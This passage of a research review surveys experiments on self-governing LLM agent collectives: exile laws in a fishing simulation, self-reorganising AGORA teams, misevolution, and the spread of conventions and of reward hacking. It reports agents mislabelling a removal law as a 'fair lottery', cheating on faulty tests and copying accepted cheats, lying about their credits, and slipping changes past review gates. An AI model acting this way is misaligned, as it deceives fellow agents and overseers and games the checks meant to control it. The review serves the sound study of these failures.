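But many of the rejections were sensible. Agents proposed 117 of the 464 exile laws under abundance, when the lake could feed everyone. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 exile laws that named their victims would have removed two or more agents at once, though a healthy lake could still feed four. A depleted lake might require exiling more agents, but rejecting such a law did not necessarily doom the group.

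Only one of those 91 laws passed. Its author, an agent running on Sonnet, described it as a "fair lottery", and the test removed four of the five agents, including the author. The law passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favour came from agents it removed. The run then reached round 12 without starvation, the only run to succeed under fatal scarcity with ordinary majority voting. The law's code contains no lottery and instead sorts members by how long they have been active, then keeps the first. Because all five had been active from the start, the sort left them in their original order, and the law kept whoever was already first. Voters who saw only a summary and a list of names could not have checked this.

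### Reasoning, a dictator and a reserve

Rehm also changed one feature of the fatal-scarcity runs at a time. In one variant, the models used extended reasoning, working through the problem at length before they proposed or voted. In another, a single agent could enact laws without a vote. In a third, the treasury started with 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. Each row covers 40 runs.

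| Variant | Successful runs | Laws enacted per run | Exile laws enacted / proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 3.7 | 5 / 147 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 | 10.6 | 47 / 156 |
| Dictator | 6 | 3.3 | 32 / 32 |
| Reserve | 11 | 5.0 | 5 / 49 |

Replacing majority voting with a dictator raised survival only to 15%, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .062), which suggests that voting was not the only obstacle. In the 15 dictator runs with Haiku, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, no agent proposed an exile law and no run succeeded, so the obstacle for these models came earlier, at the drafting stage. Dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws than majorities did, so the variant doesn't isolate the effect of concentrated power. Rehm suggests testing a dictator with extended reasoning.

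Extended reasoning and the reserve were equally successful, with 11 successes each. Groups using extended reasoning removed members in every success, but groups with a reserve kept all five members in ten of theirs.

The reserve is large enough to cover the shortfall. Nine rounds at 28 fish leave five agents 63 short, even if they save nothing earlier, and the treasury holds 100. Yet five of the eight models never succeeded with the reserve. Agents can use it only by passing a law, and GPT-5.4 Nano's agents proposed none in this variant, so the reserve stayed untouched and the community failed in all five of their runs.

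### What a preview leaves out

Agents most readily passed exile laws with what Rehm calls deferred removals, which wait for a future crisis and so did not run in the preview. In the three fatal-scarcity conditions with voting, agents passed 34% of exile laws with deferred removals and 6% of those whose preview showed a victim. The two groups of laws may have differed in other ways, so Rehm ran a controlled replay.

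The replay uses a law that Mistral Small 4 wrote and its group enacted. When the stock falls to a threshold, the law limits everyone to the minimum catch and then expels any agent whose last catch plus savings is below 7. In every test ballot, one agent had caught 5 and the others 7, so the expulsion clause would apply to the same agent each time. When Rehm set the threshold just above the current stock, the law removed that agent at once and the agent's name appeared in the preview. At a threshold of 10 fish, the law had no immediate effect and the preview was blank.

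Voters approved the immediate removal 8% of the time and the deferred one 55% of the time. Rehm also tested harmless versions of both laws, which raised the same agent's catch limit instead of expelling it. These won 60% approval when they took effect at once and 63% when deferred. The law expelling the agent therefore got about 52 percentage points less support than its harmless version when the preview showed the expulsion, and only about eight points less when it did not.

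The two removal laws differ in what they do as well as in how they are displayed. One expels an agent today, and the other does so only if the lake nearly empties, which may never happen. An agent can therefore reasonably prefer the second. Of the 66 deferred exile laws that agents enacted in the live runs, only 24 were followed by an actual removal, compared with 28 of the 31 laws whose preview had named a victim. A follow-up experiment with new ballots helps separate the effect of display from that of timing.

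| Approval | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9% | 15% |
| Removal later | 33% | 55% |

Each row compares ballots on the same law, so the 22-point drop in approval for the deferred law comes from naming the victim. Most of that drop came from voters who saw their own name. Their approval fell by 39 points, compared with 5.5 points among voters who saw a peer's name. The larger gap, between 15% and 55%, reflects timing, including the chance that the removal never happens.

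Voters' failure to notice the removal explains little of this. When the removal was deferred, two thirds of voters mentioned it in their reasons. When voters saw the source code instead of the summary, 80% mentioned it, and 35% still approved the law. Votes also differed greatly between models. In the replay, Haiku rejected the immediate removal on all 60 ballots and approved the deferred one on all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time.

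A test run shows only the branches of a program that current conditions trigger. A reviewer should therefore also run each law on invented states, such as a nearly empty lake with one agent in debt, and list everything it changes in each. Rehm points out that this is possible because the laws are written as code. In the replay, one extra test with 10 fish in the lake would have exposed the removal. But a law can have a trigger so specific that no reasonable set of tests would hit it.

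A cruder but more reliable check here would flag any law whose code can change membership, whether or not it does so in the test. A program could find such code easily, because laws in this fishery can alter only a short list of values. Someone outside the group should then be warned, or the flagged law should need more votes to pass. Warning only the voters would probably not be enough, since many of them understood the deferred law and voted for it anyway.

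### How much the wording decides

Rehm tested the effect of prompts by having agents vote on another fixed law, which immediately expels one named agent. The 5,760 ballots differed in the state of the lake, who would be expelled, and a short note at the start of the prompt.

Under fatal scarcity and with no note, voters accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest cut it to 2.5%. Rehm regards the 91% figure as an upper bound because the duty note also endorses expulsion and promises a reward for sacrifice. Under abundance, when a sacrifice would save nobody, the same notes changed the votes very little.

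Support for expelling a peer fell by 28 points when voters read a note stating that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which existed in this case. It fell by only 10 points when the note stated that the expelled agent would not survive. No software enforced the procedure, so its whole effect came from voters reading it.

An operator can therefore change which laws pass by editing one sentence of the agents' instructions, without editing the laws or the voting rule. In the minimal model, *r* and *a* stay the same and the votes *v* change. Auditors of such a collective need a history of its prompts as well as its amendments.

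These results are less solid than the number of ballots suggests. Haiku and Sonnet cast half of their votes in this test without extended reasoning, and in that half they gave the same answer on all five repetitions of every ballot, so the repetitions added no information. In the follow-up on naming and timing, Rehm also ran an analysis that counted each of the eight models as one observation, and none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The timing effect had the same direction in most models, but its size in an untested model can hardly be predicted from these results.

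### Nomic with models of different sizes

Unlike Rehm's agents, players of Nomic can amend the majority rule, and this freedom makes the game hard to automate. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) cites Suber's observation that a program to track the game would need continual modification to keep up with the rules. Rehm could execute the agents' laws only because those laws act on a short, fixed list of values.

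Peter Romero had language models of several sizes, from two model families, play Nomic. PulseAugur's automated summary, *LLM societies show mid-scale optimum for collective adaptation*, reports that medium-sized models adapted best. They were the most effective at adopting rules, made diverse amendments and reached a balanced consensus. Small models took little part in rule-making. Large models tended towards restrictive voting or gridlock, especially in groups that mixed model sizes.

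Large models may reach gridlock in Nomic even when they play well. The game's initial rules require unanimity, so one opponent can block any proposal, and its points system favours "no" votes. A strong player who wants to win therefore has good reasons to vote no, and a group of such players may change few rules.

Rehm's results match parts of this pattern. GPT-5.4 Nano's agents made hardly any laws. Sonnet's agents passed a much smaller share of their proposals than those of the smaller Haiku, and Mistral Large's passed a smaller share than Mistral Small's. But the two Qwen models differed little, and GPT-5.4 Mini's agents passed most of their proposals. Groups that passed more laws were also not more likely to survive, so how readily a group adopts rules is a poor measure of how well it adapts. Under abundance, Sonnet's groups succeeded in all five runs although they were selective about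 laws, while Mistral Small's passed 61% of proposals across the three regimes and succeeded once.

### Majority against unanimity

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compares voting rules more directly. GPT-4.1 played bargaining games in which groups had conflicting interests. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left some group worse off. Two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

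A later experiment by Ali suggests that the proposer's choice of plan, rather than the unanimity rule, causes deadlock. The model Qwen3-Next-80B played the representatives of three groups, one of whom chose one of four plans to put to a unanimous vote. Two of the plans would have benefited all three groups, but the proposer chose one of these in only 6 of 60 games. It did so in 31 of another 60 games, in which it also saw how many groups each plan would benefit. The voters approved all 37 of these proposals. In each of the other 83 games, the representative whose group stood to lose voted no.

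So the vetoes stopped only harmful plans, and the good agreements were missing because nobody proposed them. This is the reverse of Rehm's bottleneck. Even with the count, the proposer did about as well as random choice. These were one-off deals, not lasting rules, but a designer whose agents keep failing to agree should look at how the agents draft proposals before lowering the number of votes required.

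### Laws that nobody executes

In many experiments, votes are not binding. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues added elections to the fishery that Rehm later used, in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). According to Rehm, the elected leader steers the agenda and the discussion, but each agent still decides its own catch.

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gives agents one of four short scenarios about a dilemma in AI regulation. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns 10 points, and tied proposals earn 5 each. The winning rules never take effect. Despite the name, the agents also cannot change the voting procedure or the scoring, so the experiment studies persuasion and voting habits more than self-amendment.

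Hota and Jokinen ran groups of five copies of one model and groups of ten different models. The mixed groups produced a winner in 90 of 120 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of these, Llama2 won 16, and Gemma3 and Llama3 won one each. Agents voted for themselves less often in mixed groups, at rates from 3% to 44% depending on the model, than in groups of copies, where the rate reached 87% for Llama2.

The scoring encourages such self-voting. If five copies all vote for themselves, they tie and collect 25 points in total, whereas agreeing on a law earns the group only 10. An agent that had to live under the winning law might vote differently, as the agents that wrote Rehm's exile laws did when they saw their own names.

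Group size also distorts the comparison. Hota and Jokinen measure edge density, the share of possible voting links that agents actually use, and interpret the higher figure among copies (0.25, against 0.11 in mixed groups) as a sign that copies endorse one another more. But if each of *n* agents casts one vote, they use *n* of the *n*(*n* − 1) possible links, so edge density is 1/(*n* − 1). That is 0.25 for five agents and 0.11 for ten, whatever models they run on. Agents also voted for someone who had just supported them 45% of the time among copies and 16% in mixed groups, but even random votes would return a favour about twice as often in the smaller group. Groups of five different models would have made a fairer comparison with the five copies.

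## Experiments with agent teams that reorganise themselves

The five agents in Rehm's fishery could pass laws, but they all had the same job throughout. Members of a working team have different jobs, and changing who does what may matter more than changing what the rules forbid. Hwang and colleagues built a framework, AGORA, to study teams that revise both their jobs and their rules between batches of tasks.

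### How an AGORA team changes itself

An AGORA team has a chairman, several specialists and a constitution. The chairman receives each task, calls on specialists and submits the answer. The web research team, for example, starts with a planner as chairman, a web searcher, a file reader and an agent that checks and formats answers. The team then changes at three levels:

1. **Individual.** Each agent's own instructions, skills or memory change in the light of its recent work.
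2. **Relational.** Each agent writes memos on the strengths and weaknesses of teammates it worked with, and reads them in later tasks.
3. **Team.** Agents propose adding or removing roles, rewriting one another's instructions, or amending the constitution.

This loop comes from Meta-Team, the system introduced in *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In Meta-Team, the chairman alone decides on team changes, which take effect at once. Hwang and colleagues added a gate for team changes and compared four "structures of interdependence", which differ in who has a say.

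| Structure | Who proposes team changes | Peer review | Who decides | Chairman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every agent | No | Nobody; all proposals stand | Fixed |
| Collaboration | Every agent | Yes | The count of reviews for and against | Fixed |
| Conformity | Chairman | No | Chairman | Fixed |
| Competition | Chairman | Yes | Chairman, after seeing the reviews | Top scorer takes over |

The procedures favour change. Under collaboration, a proposal fails only if opposing reviews outnumber supporting ones, so an unreviewed proposal passes. If the software cannot read the decision from the chairman's model, every proposal stands. In early trials, some teams of six grew to as many as 17 roles, so the researchers capped each round at two role changes and two sets of text edits.

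The agents cannot change these procedures. In the minimal model's terms, they revise *r* while the researchers fix *a*, so AGORA tests reorganisation under a given amendment rule, not self-amendment.

### What reorganising achieved

Hwang and colleagues used three benchmarks: GAIA, which requires web research; LoCoBench, which has programming tasks in large codebases; and OfficeQA Pro, which requires calculations from hard-to-find figures in Treasury bulletins. Each team ran on a weak model, a strong one, or a mix in which only the most critical role had the strong model. Individual agents improved by one of three methods. They edited their own instructions (Meta-Team's method), a fixed strong model rewrote their skill documents (SkillOpt), or they drew on a memory bank of past attempts rated by success (MemRL). The benchmarks, model setups and improvement methods make 27 combinations.

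Evolution under the "none" structure did little. In 23 of the 27 combinations, the success rate rose by at most 4.3 percentage points, and in 11 of those it fell. In 17 combinations, the evolved team did worse than a single strong agent that evolved alone by the same method. The best result with a structure came on GAIA, where a mixed team using SkillOpt under competition solved 74.2% of the test problems, 25 points more than the 49.2% that the strong agent reached after evolving alone.

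In 24 of the 27 combinations, at least one of the other three structures beat "none". If structure made no difference, this would happen in about 20 of the 27, because the best of three would beat a fourth about three times in four. A task-by-task comparison found a statistically significant advantage in seven combinations. Hwang and colleagues warn that even these tests are optimistic because they chose the best structure after seeing the results. They also ran the evolution only once per condition, so a lucky series of revisions could explain part of any large gain.

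The best structure also depended on the team. On LoCoBench with Meta-Team's method, competition raised the all-strong team's score from 63.0% to 70.0% but cut the all-weak team's from 52.9% to 22.6%.

### Who ends up in charge

The 25-point gain followed a change of leader. At first, the weak planner relayed work to the strong web searcher, and the team scored slightly lower than the strong agent alone while making twice as many model calls. After the first batch, the web searcher became chairman through competition. The team's success rate on its 17 training problems rose from 59% to 94%, and in the final tests the web searcher usually worked alone. The original constitution barred the chairman from submitting an answer that the formatting agent had not confirmed. A chairman working alone cannot comply, so the team had either repealed that rule or stopped following it.

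Something similar happened under conformity in the all-strong LoCoBench team. Within two rounds, the team no longer had a developer and had a rule that the planner writes the code. The planner did everything, and the team's score rose from 63.0% to 87.2%. Part of such gains may come from the hardware, because tasks had a 15-minute limit and shared processors, so a team with fewer active agents may have run faster.

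Hwang and colleagues argue that these leaders beat the same model working alone because they had learned from their teammates. On GAIA, two of the web searcher's four new skill documents passed a test for improvement, while none of the solo agent's four did. This is weak evidence because a worthless revision would pass the test roughly a quarter of the time.

They also conclude that effective structures move authority to the most capable member. Competition often failed to do this. In mixed teams, whose members differ in capability, it changed the chairman seven times, and five of those changes, all on OfficeQA Pro, put a weak model in charge. The score that decides the chair has no minimum sample, so under two of the learning methods an agent could take over after solving a single task. On GAIA, the file reader took part in at most 9% of tasks but became chairman three times. The gate, which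 is the main safeguard, does not test changes of chairman, even though they were the changes that mattered most in these experiments.

A team with a strong member can still fail if its chairman is weak. When the researchers replaced the weak model with a much smaller one, the mixed GAIA team solved only 3.3% of problems, although it still included the strong web searcher. In about half of the test sessions, the chairman never submitted an answer. Eleven of the 12 evolved versions of this team stayed below 6%. In the twelfth, competition eventually made the web searcher chairman, and the team reached 65.8%. With models from the Mistral family, however, competition lowered the mixed team's LoCoBench score from 78.5% to 61.6%.

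### How small losses pass the gate

The 20 problems on which the gate compares the current and revised teams appear in neither the training nor the final tests. Let *b* be the share that the current team solves and *s* the number that the revised team solves. If the revision made no difference, the revised team's score *X* would roughly follow a binomial distribution with 20 trials and success probability *b*. The software reverts all the round's changes if *s* is below 20*b* and

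P(*X* ≤ *s*) ≤ 0.3.

This threshold is much looser than the usual 0.05. Hwang and colleagues chose it because rerunning the same team changes the outcome of about a third of the problems, so a strict test would rarely catch a real decline. They also wanted the gate to block only clear harm and leave other decisions to the team.

| Current team solves | Revised team solves | P(*X* ≤ *s*) | Result |
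|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | Kept |
| 9 | 8 | 0.41 | Kept |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | Kept |
| 10 | 7 | 0.13 | Reverted |

Three revisions can therefore take a team from 10 solved problems to 7, although the gate would revert a single revision that caused the same drop. This is a calculation from the published rule, and Hwang and colleagues report no such sequence. Their teams went through at most four rounds, which would allow a fall to 6. Over more rounds a team could fall to zero, because the gate never reverts a revision once the current team solves only one problem.

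The table treats scores as exact, but the software retests the current team in every round, and luck can easily move either score by more than one problem. Suppose that a revision lowers the team's average score by one problem in 20 and that a third of outcomes still flip at random. By a rough calculation, the gate keeps such a revision about 58% of the time, and keeps three in a row about one time in five. It keeps a single revision that lowers the average by three problems 27% of the time. Splitting that loss across three revisions still roughly doubles the expected loss, from 0.8 problems to 1.7, because the gate can keep any one of them without the others. The same noise would make the gate revert more than a quarter of harmless revisions.

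Artikis's distance test has a similar weakness, since it also measures each change from the current rules. An operator could compare every revised team with the original one as well. In the table, the second revision would then fail, because 8 is too far below 10. More test problems would also help. With 200 problems, the same rule would revert a revision that lowered the score from 100 to 90, the same proportional loss as a fall from 10 to 9.

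### Seven governments as team structures

If one structure were best for every team, designers could install it and forbid reorganisation. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) looked for such a structure by modelling agent teams on seven historical governments. The teams could not change their own structures, so the experiment compares structures that a reorganising team might choose. The table gives average scores, in percent, on PinchBench, a set of 23 short tasks that require tools.

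| Structure | Main feature | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No team | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of command | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet party-state | Chain of command | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Chain of command | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | One review office | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| US federal government | Five approval gates | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
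| Edo Japan | Parallel autonomous units | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athenian democracy | Seven voters | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Each model had a different best structure. The Tang structure, for example, came first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. On ClaweBench, a set of 104 longer tasks, chains of command came first with all three models, but the gap between the best and worst structures shrank from about 60 points to between 8 and 12. Fei and colleagues conclude that structure matters a great deal and that teams should be able to change theirs as tasks and models change. They propose a software layer to pick a structure as the work proceeds, but have not built it.

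Their headline figure, a gap of more than 57 points within one model, should be read with caution. For MiniMax, the single agent has the lowest score in that gap, and the seven governments span only 45 points. The governments span about 60 points with the other two models, but each combination was run only once. Kimi also scored zero on at least 16 of the 23 PinchBench tasks under every arrangement except the Mongol one, yet it was the strongest model on the longer benchmark. Its PinchBench scores may therefore reflect trouble with the tools more than with governance.

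Requiring approval could use up many steps or end a task early. In the Tang structure, a review office can send a plan back for revision. This worked well with MiniMax, which took about six steps per task. With Kimi, the office rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval. In the US structure, a rejection at any of the five gates ends the task. With MiniMax, 12 of the 23 tasks scored zero, and the team used two and a half times as much text per task as the Edo team but scored about half as much.

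Fei and colleagues suggest that gate density, the share of stages that are approval gates, could predict these problems. Two gated structures are too few to show that it does, and the endless rejections occurred in the one with the lower density. What happens after a rejection and whether the model can satisfy the reviewer seem at least as important.

Their software also offers a loop guard, which forces approval after a set number of rejections. This may be sensible for a draft email, but if a collective used it for rule changes, an agent could get any amendment through by proposing it often enough.

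### Losing safety while improving

AGORA and the comparison of governments both measure whether teams complete tasks, but an agent can get better at its tasks while becoming more willing to do harm. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour "misevolution" and tests four routes to it.

The first way agents can become less safe is through training of the model itself. Models trained on tasks they had generated became gradually less safe on standard tests over 200 training steps, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One agent that learned to operate a computer also stopped avoiding phishing websites.

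Memory was the second source of harm. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it distilled lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming work. With those lessons in its context, it refused 54.4%. The decline in safety can also be sudden. A simulated customer service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed.

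Third, agents made and adopted unsafe tools. Across eight models, 65.5% of test cases ended with an agent using a vulnerable tool it had built or using a sound one unsafely. When agents evaluated outside software containing hidden malicious code, the best model rejected only 7.3% of it. Neither test measured the agents before they evolved, so the results show that agents handle tools carelessly but not that evolution made them worse.

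The last route is the workflow, the sequence in which a system's parts do their work. A search process outside the system optimised a workflow for programming. The workflow it selected made three independent attempts at each task and then combined them or chose among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing in the workflow's description looked dangerous. They fell because the final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful.

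Simple warnings helped only partly. Telling the programming agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's final step raised the workflow's refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

### From single agents to collectives

Only the workflow experiment tested what Shao and colleagues call a multi-agent system, and its parts neither proposed nor approved the new workflow. The experiments on models, memory and tools tested single agents. Their results probably apply to the individual members of a team, because an AGORA agent also rewrites its instructions or accumulates memories, and two of the three learning methods have no gate at the individual level. It is less clear whether the results apply to the team as a whole, because a teammate might either catch a harmful answer or copy it.

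*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines the second possibility. In its model of imitation, agents see peers profit from breaking a rule, expect the practice to spread, and join in until it becomes the norm. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adds that selection within a population can override the safety of individual members. Both processes could occur in AGORA, where agents share memos and competition promotes whoever scores highest. Hwang and colleagues measured task success, not refusals, so their results cannot show whether either process occurred.

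*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no agent society can evolve continuously, remain completely isolated and keep its safety properties all at once. This argument does not apply to a team whose revisions must pass an outside safety test, because such a team is not isolated. AGORA's gate is not such a test, because it would accept a revision that halved refusals without changing the score.

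Shao and colleagues recommend testing every self-made change for safety before it takes effect. AGORA's own rule would be a good test for only some agents. Suppose the 20 problems were harmful requests and the score counted refusals. By the same calculation as before, an agent that refused 19 or all 20 could not lose even one refusal without triggering a reversal. If it refused 18 or fewer, the gate would again let it lose refusals one at a time.

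## Evidence from large and long-running agent populations

A safety gate can test only the changes that somebody submits to it. But agents in a population can also settle on a practice that nobody proposed, and later replace it with another in the same way.

### Conventions without a vote

The simplest experiments on such changes use the naming game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) ran it with populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. An agent remembers only its own last five encounters. Its prompt doesn't mention a population, so it has a reason to match its next partner but no reason to seek agreement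 across the whole group.

The populations still agreed on a letter. With three of the four models tested, every agent was using the same letter by about the 15th round, and populations of 200 took roughly as long. Agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just matched and switch after a mismatch, so a letter that becomes slightly more common produces more matches, and more agents adopt it. Once a population had settled on a letter, the agents kept using it indefinitely.

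Some letters won far more often than others, and tests on single agents could miss this. When the only letters were Q and M, new agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third encounter they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias comes from how the model reacts to a mixed history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45% of the time.

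Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding a "committed minority" of agents that always used the other letter. Above a critical share, these agents brought the whole population over to their letter. That share ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67% (16 agents in 24, a majority), depending on the model and on which letter the population started with. Llama 3.1 populations gave up their less favoured letter without any committed agents. In earlier experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because the agents behind the 2% figure remembered three encounters instead of five, which probably made them easier to sway.

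The critical share of agents needed to change a convention works like an amendment threshold that nobody chose, and it depends on the direction of change. A few agents may be enough to move a population from a weak convention to a strong one, but moving it back takes many more. An operator trying to restore an old practice by adding well-behaved agents could therefore need far more of them than it took to displace the practice.

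Letters are harmless and interchangeable, however, and both players gain by agreeing. The experiments show how conventions form when agents have a reason to match each other, but they provide much less evidence about habits that leave someone worse off.

### Why a small pilot can mislead

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how the outcome changes with group size. Running thousands of live agents is expensive, so the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated populations from those probabilities. With two words and a memory of up to five encounters, there are (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 histories. The simulations closely matched live agents in the researchers' checks.

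The experiments used eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded. A single GPT-4o agent has no clear preference between "White" and "African", but larger groups of these agents were more likely to settle on "African".

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, luck in the first few encounters decides the winner. In a large group the luck averages out, and slight tendencies in how agents respond to their memories decide it instead. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. Then

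d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts agents leaving state *k* and the second counts agents entering it. The population as a whole no longer changes randomly, so the model's tendencies and the starting point determine the result. Complete agreement on either word is a fixed point of the equation. For most combinations of model and word pair, either agreement on the less favoured word is unstable, or both agreements are stable and a new population starts from a point that leads to the favoured one. Large Llama populations were an exception for two word pairs, never reaching agreement when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

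The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Group size could also reverse the preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Testing a collective on a small scale before deployment can mislead the operator. Ten GPT-4o agents settle on "White" in 28% of runs, but a population of 1,000 practically never does. Repeating that test would reveal the more common outcome, but a test with four Llama agents would indicate the wrong word however often the operator repeated it. Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, rather than a conflict with human values. They assume that all the agents share a model and that any agent can meet any other.

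### How a forbidden practice spreads

No instruction forbade any of the letters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents also pick up a practice that their instructions prohibit. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests. One test was wrong and correct code always failed it, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions banned code written for specific test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

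Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read the code their teammates had submitted and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The check was supposed to enforce the rules, but the agents seem to have treated it more like a way of approving new ones. The ban remained in everyone's instructions, while the record showed that the check accepted code that broke it. The check also contributed to the first cheating, in new teams with nothing yet in the record. In those teams, 33% of agents cheated, and Vaid traced most of that to one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without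 it.

Rejecting a cheat afterwards did not stop other agents from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat. The same could happen in a team like those in AGORA, where the software reverts a bad revision but the agents may remember how it worked.

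Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first of two programming problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

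The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid controlled where the first cheater was but not which agents had cheating neighbours later. If a problem is easy to cheat on, an agent and its neighbours will all cheat more, whether or not they influence one another. The problem clearly affected how much agents cheated, because on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater.

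The actions of honest agents, and their timing, made a large difference. One cheater in an unlabelled record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. A note in the record from an honest agent explaining why it had stopped had almost no effect.

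The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, respectively, so replacing agents may clear a bad habit better than correcting them.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to other models. Accepted cheats spread among agents running on every OpenAI model tested and on two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

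### Five towns with amendable constitutions

These experiments last a few rounds and don't let the agents change the written rules. The towns of Emergence World ran for 15 days, and their agents could amend their constitution or ignore it. Akkil and colleagues set up five towns with the same ten characters, rules and starting resources. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

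| Town | Alive at the end | Voting | Articles added | Actions that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate, 55% to 85% in favour | 12 | 5.3% |
| Mixed | 3 | The most votes, about 55% in favour | 15 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 | 4.6% |
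| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes | 0 | 0.4% |

Agents must spend credits to restore their energy, and they die when their energy runs out. In the Grok town, punches and thefts began within 90 minutes, and every agent was dead within the first week. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly fought, but they did not coordinate either, and no one voted on the proposals that were made. Akkil and colleagues define collapse as the loss of more than half the agents. By that definition the mixed town also collapsed, although they label it "complexity".

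The 98% approval rate in the Claude town is hard to interpret. It looks like rubber-stamping, and Akkil and colleagues place it in that band, but voting can end before every agent has voted. A proposal needs seven of ten votes, and the proposer's vote counts automatically, so voting ends as soon as six others agree. The town averaged 5.7 recorded votes per proposal, so most proposals probably passed before the last three agents had voted. Up to three agents could have opposed every one of those proposals without appearing in the figures.

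The setup also encouraged the agents to legislate, so the 32 articles were not spontaneous. Voting is compulsory, and an agent that gets a proposal accepted regains "influence", one of the needs it has to maintain. Some of the content also came from the prompts. One of the first measures was a tax on inactivity, proposed by Flora, whose role description sets the goal of an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. The prompts help explain what the Claude agents legislated about, but not why they legislated and the GPT-5-mini agents did not, since every town had the same prompts.

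New articles did not always improve behaviour. The Claude town committed no thefts, assaults or arson, but it had more confirmed deception than any other town. In 18 confirmed cases, agents told others that they had no credits and were about to shut down when the ledger showed that they still had credits. The town had adopted a standard that public claims must be testable, and its agents then ran at least two "experiments" in which they deliberately spread false claims to see who would believe them. The new articles rewarded this sort of work. A monitor that counted only listed crimes would have recorded no violations in this town.

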